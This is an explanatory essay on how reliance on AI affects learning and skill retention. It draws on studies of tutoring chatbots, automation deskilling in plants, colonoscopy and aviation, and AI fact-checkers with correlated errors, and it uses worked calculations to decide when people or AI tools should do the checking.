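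The benefit of feedback is promising but uncertain. Because Maier and colleagues had predicted that feedback would help, they used one-sided tests, which detect an effect only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. For test scores, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.98 to 2.33, which just includes 1, or no effect. Feedback also only raised people to the level of those who had practised without AI, who scored 65%.

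The feedback seems to have worked by interrupting a run of requests. When neither group had the points, 38% of people with feedback and 39% of people without it asked for at least one complete answer. But after asking for one, people with feedback asked for the next one 55.9% of the time, compared with 69.7% for people without it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep students from habitually handing over their work. The feedback did not make people better at predicting their own scores, so it may have changed what they did without making them more aware of what they knew.

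The points may have failed because they discouraged useful help too. People who could earn them used the assistant less often, but a large share of their requests were still for complete answers. Shaw and Nave could not tell whether money or immediate feedback had led people to reject more wrong AI advice. Maier and colleagues' results are weak evidence that feedback matters more. The comparison is loose because the points in their study were worth no money and the feedback covered how people used AI as well as whether their answers were right.

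A teacher could adapt the message to checking AI output. After handing in an AI-assisted essay, a student might read that she opened two of the seven sources the chatbot cited, so she cannot yet know whether the other five support her argument. No one has tested such a message, and to write it, an AI would need a record of which sources the student opened.

### Making answers harder to get

Access to AI did not clearly harm learning in Maier and colleagues' experiment. People who had the assistant without feedback or points scored 62% on the final test, compared with 65% for those who had no AI. The uncertainty around that gap is wide enough to include a loss as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. But Maier and colleagues suggest a reason the two results may really differ. Their assistant gave complete answers only when people explicitly asked for them, and fewer than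 40% of those who had it without feedback or points ever did. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% said they had used the AI mainly to get answers.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports another experiment, which varied the cost of asking an AI for help. People solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which some of them could request this help, and they asked for it more often when it was cheap. Between the first and last phases, the rate of earning rewards rose by 1.95 for people without AI, 1.66 for people with expensive help and 1.32 for people with cheap help. This order fits the idea that easy help reduces learning, but the evidence is weak, because even the difference between no AI and cheap help was not significant at the usual threshold in a one-sided test.

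An assistant that refuses to give answers makes them even harder to get, and GPT Tutor shows that this can prevent a loss. It worked in a classroom where a teacher and another staff member stopped pupils from opening other websites, but a student at home can leave the tutor and ask an ordinary chatbot. Maier and colleagues cite research in which people got around such restrictions, and other research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system. Weaker learners most need the practice, so a tutor that drives them away could widen the gap between them and their classmates.

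Schools can also delay the use of AI. In a review of research on generative AI and learning, Microsoft (2025) advises against introducing it before students have mastered the basics of a subject. It also recommends teaching students about AI's limitations so that they can assess its output, and designing tools that encourage engagement, for instance by limiting copying and pasting. Waiting makes sense if students need knowledge to check AI output, but teachers still have to decide how much is enough. For fractions, a teacher could ask pupils to explain why 2/3 + 1/4 cannot be 3/7. A similar test would be harder to choose for history or law, where mistakes vary more.

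A learner who already uses AI can solve a problem first and ask the chatbot afterwards. She then gets the practice that Bastani and colleagues' pupils missed, and she can check the chatbot's answer against one she reached independently. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, and finding out which gives her practice in tracing errors. This takes longer than asking straight away, so a learner with ten problems and little time will be tempted to ask first. None of these experiments compared the two orders, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

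## Weighing what offloading costs people who already have the skill

An accountant who reconciled invoices by hand for ten years before AI took over the job knows what a wrong total looks like, so she should catch more of the AI's mistakes than a beginner would, at least at first. We know less about whether she still would after five years of only reading its reports, because most of the evidence comes from power plants, cockpits and hospitals rather than from people who use chatbots.

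### How automation removes the practice it relies on

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about the operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators used to maintain the skill to take over through the routine work that the machine now does. They therefore have less practice, even though handling a failure takes more skill than routine work.

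Bainbridge applied this to both manual and cognitive skills. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only monitored the plant for a long time may become a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. In manually run plants, some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but an operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for that.

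A payroll clerk might handle 200 cases a month, ten of them unusual. If an AI system takes over the ordinary cases and passes her the unusual ones, she no longer works on the 190 that kept her familiar with a normal payslip. If the system then fails to flag an unusual case, she has to find it among cases she never worked on.

Watching a machine is also hard. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". If a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for overruling it.

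The first people to supervise a machine can draw on skills from years of manual work, but their successors will not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice.

This argument rests on reasoning and doesn't measure how fast skills fade. An office worker can also usually take time to look something up, unlike the operator of a plant that is going out of control. But *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, which reviewed case studies from three fields, found that the problem remained even though machines had become faster and more reliable since 1983.

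### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known test of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and removing them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, the software was switched on or off according to the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after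 the software arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the software was introduced, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

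However, anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 points (6 / 0.208) for age alone to lower the rate by six points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59. The later group also included more men, who tend to have more adenomas.

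Workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres gave the freed places to people on the waiting list. Those people may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took, which might have shown whether the doctors hurried.

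With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had it. This is puzzling because in a meta-analysis of 20 trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, such software raised detection by about eight percentage points. The doctors' own performance may have dropped so far that the software couldn't make up for it. If so, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose performance it had already worsened. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower detection both with and without the software. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance.

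Margondai and colleagues report another objection from critics, that if doctors had lost skill, other measures of detection should also have declined significantly, and they did not. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about a fifth was similar to the drop in the main measure and narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas held steady at about 0.06 per examination, but they were so rare that the data could not rule out a rise or fall of nearly half.

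Even if the software caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected help from AI. Such a lapse would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and retraining would be the wrong remedy.

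A longer study in Japan found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. It analysed 4,712 examinations, matched so that the patients with and without AI were similar. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before AI arrived kept improving when they worked without it. Those who had started with lower rates showed no significant change. The study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so the doctors who improved might have done so anyway.

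It also prompted a dispute in 2026. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal by Henry and East (2026), points out that doctors found more large adenomas and about twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. Henry and East suggest that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* attributes the results to unmeasured differences between the patients, since there were only 47 cancers and most were too large to miss even without software. This is plausible, but if such differences remained after matching, changes in the patients over three years could also have hidden a decline in skill. The team accepts that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, patients and methods to allow a firm conclusion.

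### Which skills fade first

Research on pilots suggests that how much people lose by offloading depends on the skill. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, although many rarely did so at work. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step, and recognising instrument failures.

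Bainbridge had expected manual skills to deteriorate, so their survival is good news for pilots, but it is less reassuring for people who check AI output. Their manual work is trivial, since anyone who can open an election website today will still be able to in five years. The rest of the check resembles what the pilots found difficult. The accountant has to remember which files the AI should have covered, notice that one is missing and decide what to do about it.

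The pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. People who supervise a machine actively may therefore keep more of their skill than people who monitor it passively. If the same holds for AI, careful checking would help preserve the ability to check, but perfunctory checking would not. However, Casner and colleagues tested a small number of pilots and did not know how well each had performed before years of automation, so the pilots whose minds wandered may always have been weaker at navigation.

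Office workers can also forget how to carry out procedures. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, but accounting is closer than flying or surgery to the work most chatbot users do.

### Reasons for less alarm

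People have worried about earlier tools too. Much of the evidence on those tools is reassuring, but little of it concerns people who had a skill and then stopped using it.

Parts of the "Google effect" have failed to replicate, including in the Social Sciences Replication Project, a large effort to repeat published experiments. This removes one reason to expect harm, but it is not evidence that generative AI is safe. The original experiments tested whether people remembered specific information, and someone can forget facts without getting worse at judging an argument.

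The classroom research on calculators is more positive, but those students were still learning mathematics. An accountant who hands an entire reconciliation to AI is more like an adult who learned long division and then used a calculator for thirty years. Many such adults have probably forgotten the method, and few have suffered for it, because calculators almost never get a division wrong. Chatbots do make mistakes, so their users need the old skill more.

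Benge and Scullin (2025) found that older adults who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, which counts against the idea of "digital dementia", a general mental decline caused by digital devices. But cognitive impairment is a much broader problem than deskilling, and the accountants who forgot their procedures may have been cognitively healthy.

Some of the evidence on older tools is less reassuring. In a study of satellite navigation, also cited by Margondai and colleagues, people who habitually relied on it had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over the following three years. This is a correlation, and people may have used satellite navigation more because they were losing their sense of direction.

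Losing a skill can be harmless if nobody needs it any more. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. The example is encouraging, but it depends on the new method also solving the problems that the old skill solved. People still need to be able to check AI output as long as they are expected to catch its errors.

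### A mathematical model of decline and gain

Nobody has yet followed people's abilities through many years of AI use. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, explored what could happen with a set of equations. Their model tracks two broad abilities, reasoning about unfamiliar problems (X) and accumulated knowledge (Y), on a scale like that of an IQ test. Each ability tends to fade and each supports the other. In simplified form, the equation for reasoning is:

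dX/dt = a + (b + w × H) × X + c × Y

Here dX/dt is the yearly change in reasoning, a is a constant input, b is the rate at which reasoning fades, and c is the support reasoning gets from knowledge. The effect of AI at full strength is w, which is negative if harmful and positive if helpful. H runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much of that effect applies. It rises as the AI becomes more capable relative to the person.

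The researchers chose a = 8.37, b = −0.244 and c = 0.125. Without AI, someone with a reasoning score of 87.7 and a knowledge score of 104.5 keeps those scores, because the three terms cancel out. Suppose that AI at full strength would make reasoning fade 50% faster, so w = −0.122. With the researchers' benchmark AI scores, H is 0.08, and reasoning would at first fall by 0.122 × 0.08 × 87.7, or about 0.86 points a year. With an AI equal to the person, H would be 0.5, and reasoning would at first fall by about 5.3 points a year. The fall then slows as the person approaches a new stable level.

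AI may also help people turn reasoning into knowledge, as a good tutor would, and a second equation for Y includes this benefit. Here n is the harm to reasoning and p is the benefit, each as a proportion of the normal rate it changes. Both knowledge and reasoning end up lower if p is smaller than n, and higher if p is more than about 1.89 times n. In between, knowledge rises while reasoning falls. With n at 0.5, for example, a p of 0.7 raises knowledge by 3.4 points and lowers reasoning by 2.1. Someone with these changes might recognise more false statements about familiar subjects but be worse at judging statements about new ones.

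Other settings produce a tipping point. If AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge past that point, the stable level disappears and both abilities keep falling.

The model cannot show which of these outcomes is likely, because Jolakoski and colleagues chose the size of AI's effects instead of estimating it from data. They also treated everyone as alike and assumed that one scale can measure both human and machine ability. The model describes general abilities, not particular skills such as reconciling invoices, and it has no term for unaided practice. It does show that heavy use of AI need not lead to a decline, since the result depends on whether people keep reasoning as they acquire knowledge.

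### How much unaided work keeps a skill

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She didn't say how short the period could be. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand, for example when their workload is low, but it didn't specify a number of hours or landings.

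Casner and colleagues' results suggest that the type of practice matters as much as the amount. A pilot who steers by hand while the computer displays the route is practising the skill that lasts best. To maintain the skills that fade faster, he would have to work out his position and next step without the display. Likewise, an accountant who retypes the AI's figures into a spreadsheet gets little useful practice. She needs to start from the folder of invoices and decide what belongs in the total.

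Medicine has no measure of how much unaided practice preserves a skill either. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers in the Polish study, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". A hospital could schedule AI-free days, but the Polish centres in effect had them, because the software was switched off on certain dates during the trial. Their doctors did 648 of the 1,382 later examinations (47%) without AI, and their unaided detection rate still fell. In Japan, where half of the rooms had no AI, the unaided rate did not fall. Because the results differed despite similar amounts of unaided work, a hospital cannot learn from either study how much is enough.

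In ordinary practice, doctors may do far less unaided work than that. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a survey of 124 doctors in the US health system for military veterans. About three-quarters of them used AI in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies. The study found higher adenoma detection after AI became available, but did not test how the doctors would do if they lost it.

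Until someone measures how much unaided practice maintains a skill, a workplace has to pick a starting amount and adjust it. Suppose an accountant does 30 reconciliations a month, each taking an hour by hand or 20 minutes with AI. Using AI for all of them saves her 20 hours. If she does three by hand for practice, she gives up two of those hours, a tenth of the time saved. If her unaided work gets slower or less accurate over the year, she can practise more often.

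It would be wasteful to do this for every skill. Eric Poon, an executive at Duke Health, asks in Tanner's article which skills doctors need to retain. One way to decide is to consider what would happen if the AI were unavailable or wrong. The accountant can safely forget how to format a report, but if she is the only person who would notice a missing month, she still needs to know how to put the accounts together.

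Practice also needs feedback. The accountant could get it by finishing a reconciliation herself, then running the AI on the same files and tracing every difference, like a learner who solves a problem before asking the chatbot. She can't rehearse errors that nobody has seen yet, so practising general methods, such as comparing a total with last year's, is better than memorising a list of known faults.

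Working without AI may put a doctor's patients at risk. If the software finds more adenomas, patients examined without it are more likely to go home with one undetected. With material that can wait, such as a stored scan, the doctor can record her own reading before switching on the AI. Doing the same during a colonoscopy would mean examining the bowel twice, so practice on recorded examinations may be safer, although it doesn't train her to steer the camera.

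## Deciding when an AI tool may do the checking

An accountant who wants to keep her skill has a reason to do some of the checks herself, but an AI checker could do the rest. It won't skim the five-hundredth date as a tired person might. It can open all seven sources behind an essay when the student has time for only two. It may also catch errors that its user doesn't know enough to spot.

Whether to hand over a check depends on how many errors the AI checker catches and on what happens to the user's own judgement.

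### What the checker has to see

A user asked an AI system what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give the cost. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) showed this answer to an AI checker three times without the passages, and each time it found nothing wrong. When they included the passages, it pointed out that the first gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

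The researchers, who work for the company Hosho, ran the same comparison on a large set of claims with known labels. They scored three checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a checker flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. The checkers scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The checkers' prices differed at least tenfold, but even the best checker without the source did far worse than the worst checker with it.

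An AI tool can check a claim even when the source isn't short or tidy. In another test, hiding the right document among ten irrelevant ones lowered the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

A checker that lacks the relevant material can also make work worse. When an AI system revised its work using comments from a checker that could not see the instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling it to revise without any comments raised the share to 87%. If the volunteer asks a second chatbot to correct her leaflet, she should therefore paste in the state's official page too.

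### A month of checking news with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. Two were real and two were AI-generated. They then discussed each item with a chatbot that could search the web and had instructions to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the item again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

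The chatbot raised people's accuracy by 21.3 percentage points on average while they were using it. Those who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right answer kept it in 99%.

Participants' unaided judgement got worse over the month. On new items they judged straight after using the chatbot, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the drop came from fake items they took for real.

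But accuracy at the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot that day, did not clearly change. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0 (95% confidence interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 higher). A lasting loss of skill should have appeared here too. Rani and colleagues suggest that part of the drop came from short-term dependence or tiredness after each conversation, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

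The study also doesn't show that the chatbot caused the drop. No group did the same task without AI, and people who judged news alone for three 40-minute sessions might also have grown careless. The researchers spread 49 items over the sessions, so the last ones may have been harder. Establishing a lasting loss would require a comparison group and a test well after the last use of AI.

The chatbot was also unusually reliable because the researchers had removed the six of their 55 items that their system classified wrongly. Participants had little reason to doubt it and no chance to practise catching its mistakes. The 21-point gain therefore overstates what the same chatbot would achieve on unfiltered news.

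Participants' own impressions were unreliable. Eighteen of the 67 began as sceptics but became more confident in the AI over the month, and some of them said it had taught them to spot false stories. Another participant was more candid about the chatbot's fact-checking: "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process".

When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do better on fake items afterwards, though not during the conversation. This fits the Turkish school experiment, in which a tutor that gave hints avoided the losses that open chat caused. The chatbot finding is weak evidence, because the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies and some would correlate with accuracy by chance.

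### When the checker is wrong or unsure

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with a much less reliable checker, ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the United States, and some participants also saw ChatGPT's fact-checks. ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, but it recognised only three of the 20 true ones, called four false and was unsure about the other 13.

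These fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. The researchers measured discernment as the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who had to see the AI's fact-checks than in the control group, a difference that may be due to chance. Fact-checks written by humans raised discernment by 18 points.

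The clear harm was limited to particular headlines. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by about 9 points. The second result is more awkward for designers, because an "unsure" answer should prompt people to check for themselves, and some apparently took it as a sign that the story might be true. Current models make far fewer mistakes than ChatGPT 3.5, so its error rates are out of date, but people may still misread an uncertain answer in the same way.

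### Giving people the evidence instead of a verdict

A tool could also find the evidence and leave the verdict to its user. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes one such proposal, evaluative AI, in which a system presents the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one.

In their own experiment, which tested something slightly different, 208 people each saw eight claims. Each claim came with an AI system's verdict, a score for how certain the system was, and two documents they could click to open. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

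Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not it was certain. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed flawed. The more people trusted the AI, the more they tended to use its explanations instead of the documents. This makes errors harder to catch, because the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict were also the least likely to check it against the documents.

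Everyone in this experiment saw a verdict and could open the evidence, so it cannot show whether removing the verdict reduces overreliance. In the first trial runs, the researchers asked people to decide whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to make them pay attention to it. They made this change after only three sessions, but people's behavior in those sessions suggests that some will check for themselves if they have the evidence in front of them and enough time.

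People make less use of links to evidence elsewhere. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources, even though they opened any of the sources only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suspect that the sources' credibility mattered more than their contents. For the volunteer, a tool might show the deadline sentence from the state's page beside the sentence in the leaflet, without a green tick. She would still have to compare the two dates, but she wouldn't have to find the page.

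### Why a second model is not an independent check

Checking a chatbot's answer with another company's chatbot is less reliable than it seems, because the two models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the errors of more than 350 models in total across three datasets. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model to mark another's answers, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

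More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. If two such models are each wrong on 8% of items, the second would also be wrong on about 62% (7.7 × 8%) of the items the first gets wrong, so it would catch only about 38% of the first one's errors.

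Adding more models helps less than one might expect. A standard formula converts a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For the three models above, ρ was 0.56, so n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. With ρ at 0.391, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Some of those cases were debatable, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed.

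A majority vote among models can be less accurate than one good model. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could have told which one from the votes alone.

However, some evidence suggests that different models often make different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that when three leading models checked whether AI agents had met a list of requirements, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Whether that is low depends on how often the models were wrong. If overlap means the share of two checkers' combined errors that both made, checkers with independent errors would overlap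 by about 5% if each were wrong on 10% of items, and by about 18% if each were wrong on 30%. The overlap probably also varies with the task.

A review by a different model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had AI models review 30 pieces of AI-generated code and text containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One of its reviews combined with one by another company's model found 56.7%, so even the best pairing missed more than two-fifths. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than that pairing, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Starting a new conversation with the original model made no reliable difference. Song also found gaps in the records of the same-model reviews, which makes the comparison less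 certain.

In a hypothetical example, an organisation produces 1,000 AI outputs, of which 50 are wrong. An AI checker that catches 80% of errors finds 40 and misses 10. If it shares blind spots with the model that wrote the outputs, and this cuts its catch rate to 40%, it finds 20 and misses 30. A manager who had measured the 80% rate on made-up errors would believe that only 10 remained. Testing the checker on real errors from the model in use would avoid this mistake.

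False alarms add to the work. If the checker also flags 5% of the 950 sound outputs, someone has to examine about 48 more items. With the higher catch rate, fewer than half of the 88 flagged outputs contain errors. The 912 outputs that pass contain 10 errors, or about 1.1%, so errors are much rarer than before for anyone who reads these outputs as a last safeguard. Radiologists missed a larger share of cancers when cancers were rare, and these readers will probably miss a larger share of errors too.

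### Proof checkers

People can leave some checks to a machine almost without reservation. A proof checker, for example, is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from what came before. The author has to write the proof in a special language, such as Lean. The checker applies the same mechanical test whoever wrote the step, so it does not share an AI model's blind spots, and it rejects an invalid argument however persuasive it is.

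This lets people accept work that nobody could read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude spent 11 days writing a 13-million-line proof of the theorem in Lean. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took experts months to verify.

Programmers can use the same method to prove that software behaves in a certain way. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

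People still have to decide whether the proved statement is the one that matters. The library proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) show that 239 test programs will finish without crashing or misusing memory, but only for inputs under 64 megabytes and on a model of one kind of computer. They don't show that the output is correct, so a library for displaying photographs could meet that standard and still show every photograph upside down.

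A proof can also be valid but worthless. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list and states the requirement as "no item is smaller than the one before it". A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and a proof checker will accept the proof, because the programmer forgot to require that the result contain the original items. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes an automatic test for proofs that are not tied to any stated requirement, but the test cannot check whether the requirement matches what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make.

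Checking the formal statements takes less reading than checking the proofs, but it is not trivial. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, which describes checking the proofs behind a cryptographic system, notes that a full protocol can require people to review a thousand lines of Lean. The team compared each formal statement side by side with its English version, and found this much easier than checking every argument by hand.

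Most office work has no precise statement to prove, but parts of it do. A short program can list the files in the invoice folder and compare them with the files the AI's report used. It would flag missing March invoices every time, provided someone had thought to check that the report was complete.

### Choosing who checks

The earlier calculation, which compared a check's benefit with its cost, can be extended to choose between checking something oneself, giving it to an AI checker and not checking at all. The value of a check is

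V = e × d × h − c + s

As before, e is the chance of a harmful error, d is the chance that the check catches it, h is the harm it would do, and c is the time the check takes, with h and c in minutes. For an AI checker, c includes the time people spend on false alarms. The new term, s, is the value of the check as practice for keeping a skill, also in minutes, and is usually zero for an AI check. Not checking has a V of zero, and the best option has the highest V.

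The volunteer's leaflet and an accountant's monthly reconciliation give different answers. The figures are invented, and they leave out s for the moment.

| Task | Own check | AI check | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline on 500 leaflets (e = 0.02, h = 6,000) | 0.02 × 0.9 × 6,000 − 3 = 105 | 0.02 × 0.4 × 6,000 − 1 = 47 | 0 |
| One month's reconciliation (e = 0.04, h = 600) | 0.04 × 0.9 × 600 − 60 = −38.4 | 0.04 × 0.7 × 600 − 5 = 11.8 | 0 |

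The volunteer should check the deadline herself. Six thousand minutes is a crude estimate of the harm from votes that people might lose, but on these numbers her own check is better whenever an error would do more than 200 minutes' worth of harm. The AI check has a low catch rate here because she is asking a second chatbot without giving it the official page. She could raise the rate by pasting the page in, but she would already have the page open and could read the date herself.

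She could also use both checks. If the AI catches 40% of the errors she misses, the two checks together catch 94% and are worth about 109 minutes, slightly more than her own check alone. But she may look less carefully if she knows another check will follow. If her catch rate falls from 90% to below about 85%, she would be better off checking alone.

Repeating the whole reconciliation by hand would take the accountant an hour and prevent too little harm to justify the time. An AI checker with access to the folder is the best choice, unless the practice she gets from doing it by hand is worth more than about 50 minutes to her (11.8 + 38.4). The first few she does each month may well be worth that much, but the thirtieth almost certainly isn't. The value of practice, s, would be much larger for a trainee who has yet to learn the job, so she should do more reconciliations herself.

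The AI checker's catch rate is the least certain number, but the accountant needs only a rough estimate, because the AI check is better than no check as long as it catches more than about 21% of errors (5 / 24). She can estimate the rate by running the checker on old reconciliations with known mistakes, and she should repeat the test whenever the checker or the AI that prepares the accounts changes.

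## Testing whether the training worked

Suppose the community centre's manager trains his volunteers to open the state's election website whenever they copy a date from a chatbot. He wants to know whether they now do this without deciding to, whether they have become better at judging what they read, and whether either change will last. These questions need different tests. He also has to take the same measurements before the training, because afterwards he can't measure how often the volunteers checked without it.

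### Does the check start by itself?

The most direct test is to remove the reminders. The manager takes down the posters, stops the practice sessions and waits a few weeks. He then uses browser records to count how often volunteers copied a date and how often they then opened the website. If they opened it on 30 of 40 occasions, the rate is 75%, but with so few occasions the true rate could plausibly be between 60% and 86%. He should tell volunteers at the outset that he will sample the records, but not when, since they may check more often if they know the timing.

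This count shows whether the behaviour lasted, but not whether it is automatic. A conscientious volunteer who decides to check each time will have the same record as one who checks out of habit. The records also don't show whether a volunteer read the page, so the manager still has to look for signs of empty checks.

Habit researchers usually measure automaticity by asking people about it, as Lally and colleagues did. *Towards parsimony in habit measurement* (Gardner, Abraham and colleagues, 2012) reduced a longer questionnaire to four statements. A volunteer would rate, usually from 1 to 7, how much she agrees that opening the election website after copying a date is something she does automatically, does without having to consciously remember, does without thinking, and starts doing before she notices.

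Her score is the average of the four ratings. Across 28 tests with nearly 8,500 people, the average correlation between people's scores and how often they performed the behaviour was 0.41. The scores therefore accounted for about 17% (0.41 squared) of the differences between people in how often they did it.

The manager should ask about opening the page, not about the whole check. If volunteers say they compare the two dates "without thinking", a high score may be a bad sign. He can also repeat the questions to see whether the habit is still getting stronger. In *Age differences in routine formation*, people rated a new pill-taking routine on days 1, 7, 14, 21 and 28. But every questionnaire reminds volunteers to check, so he should stop sending them well before the weeks of unprompted observation.

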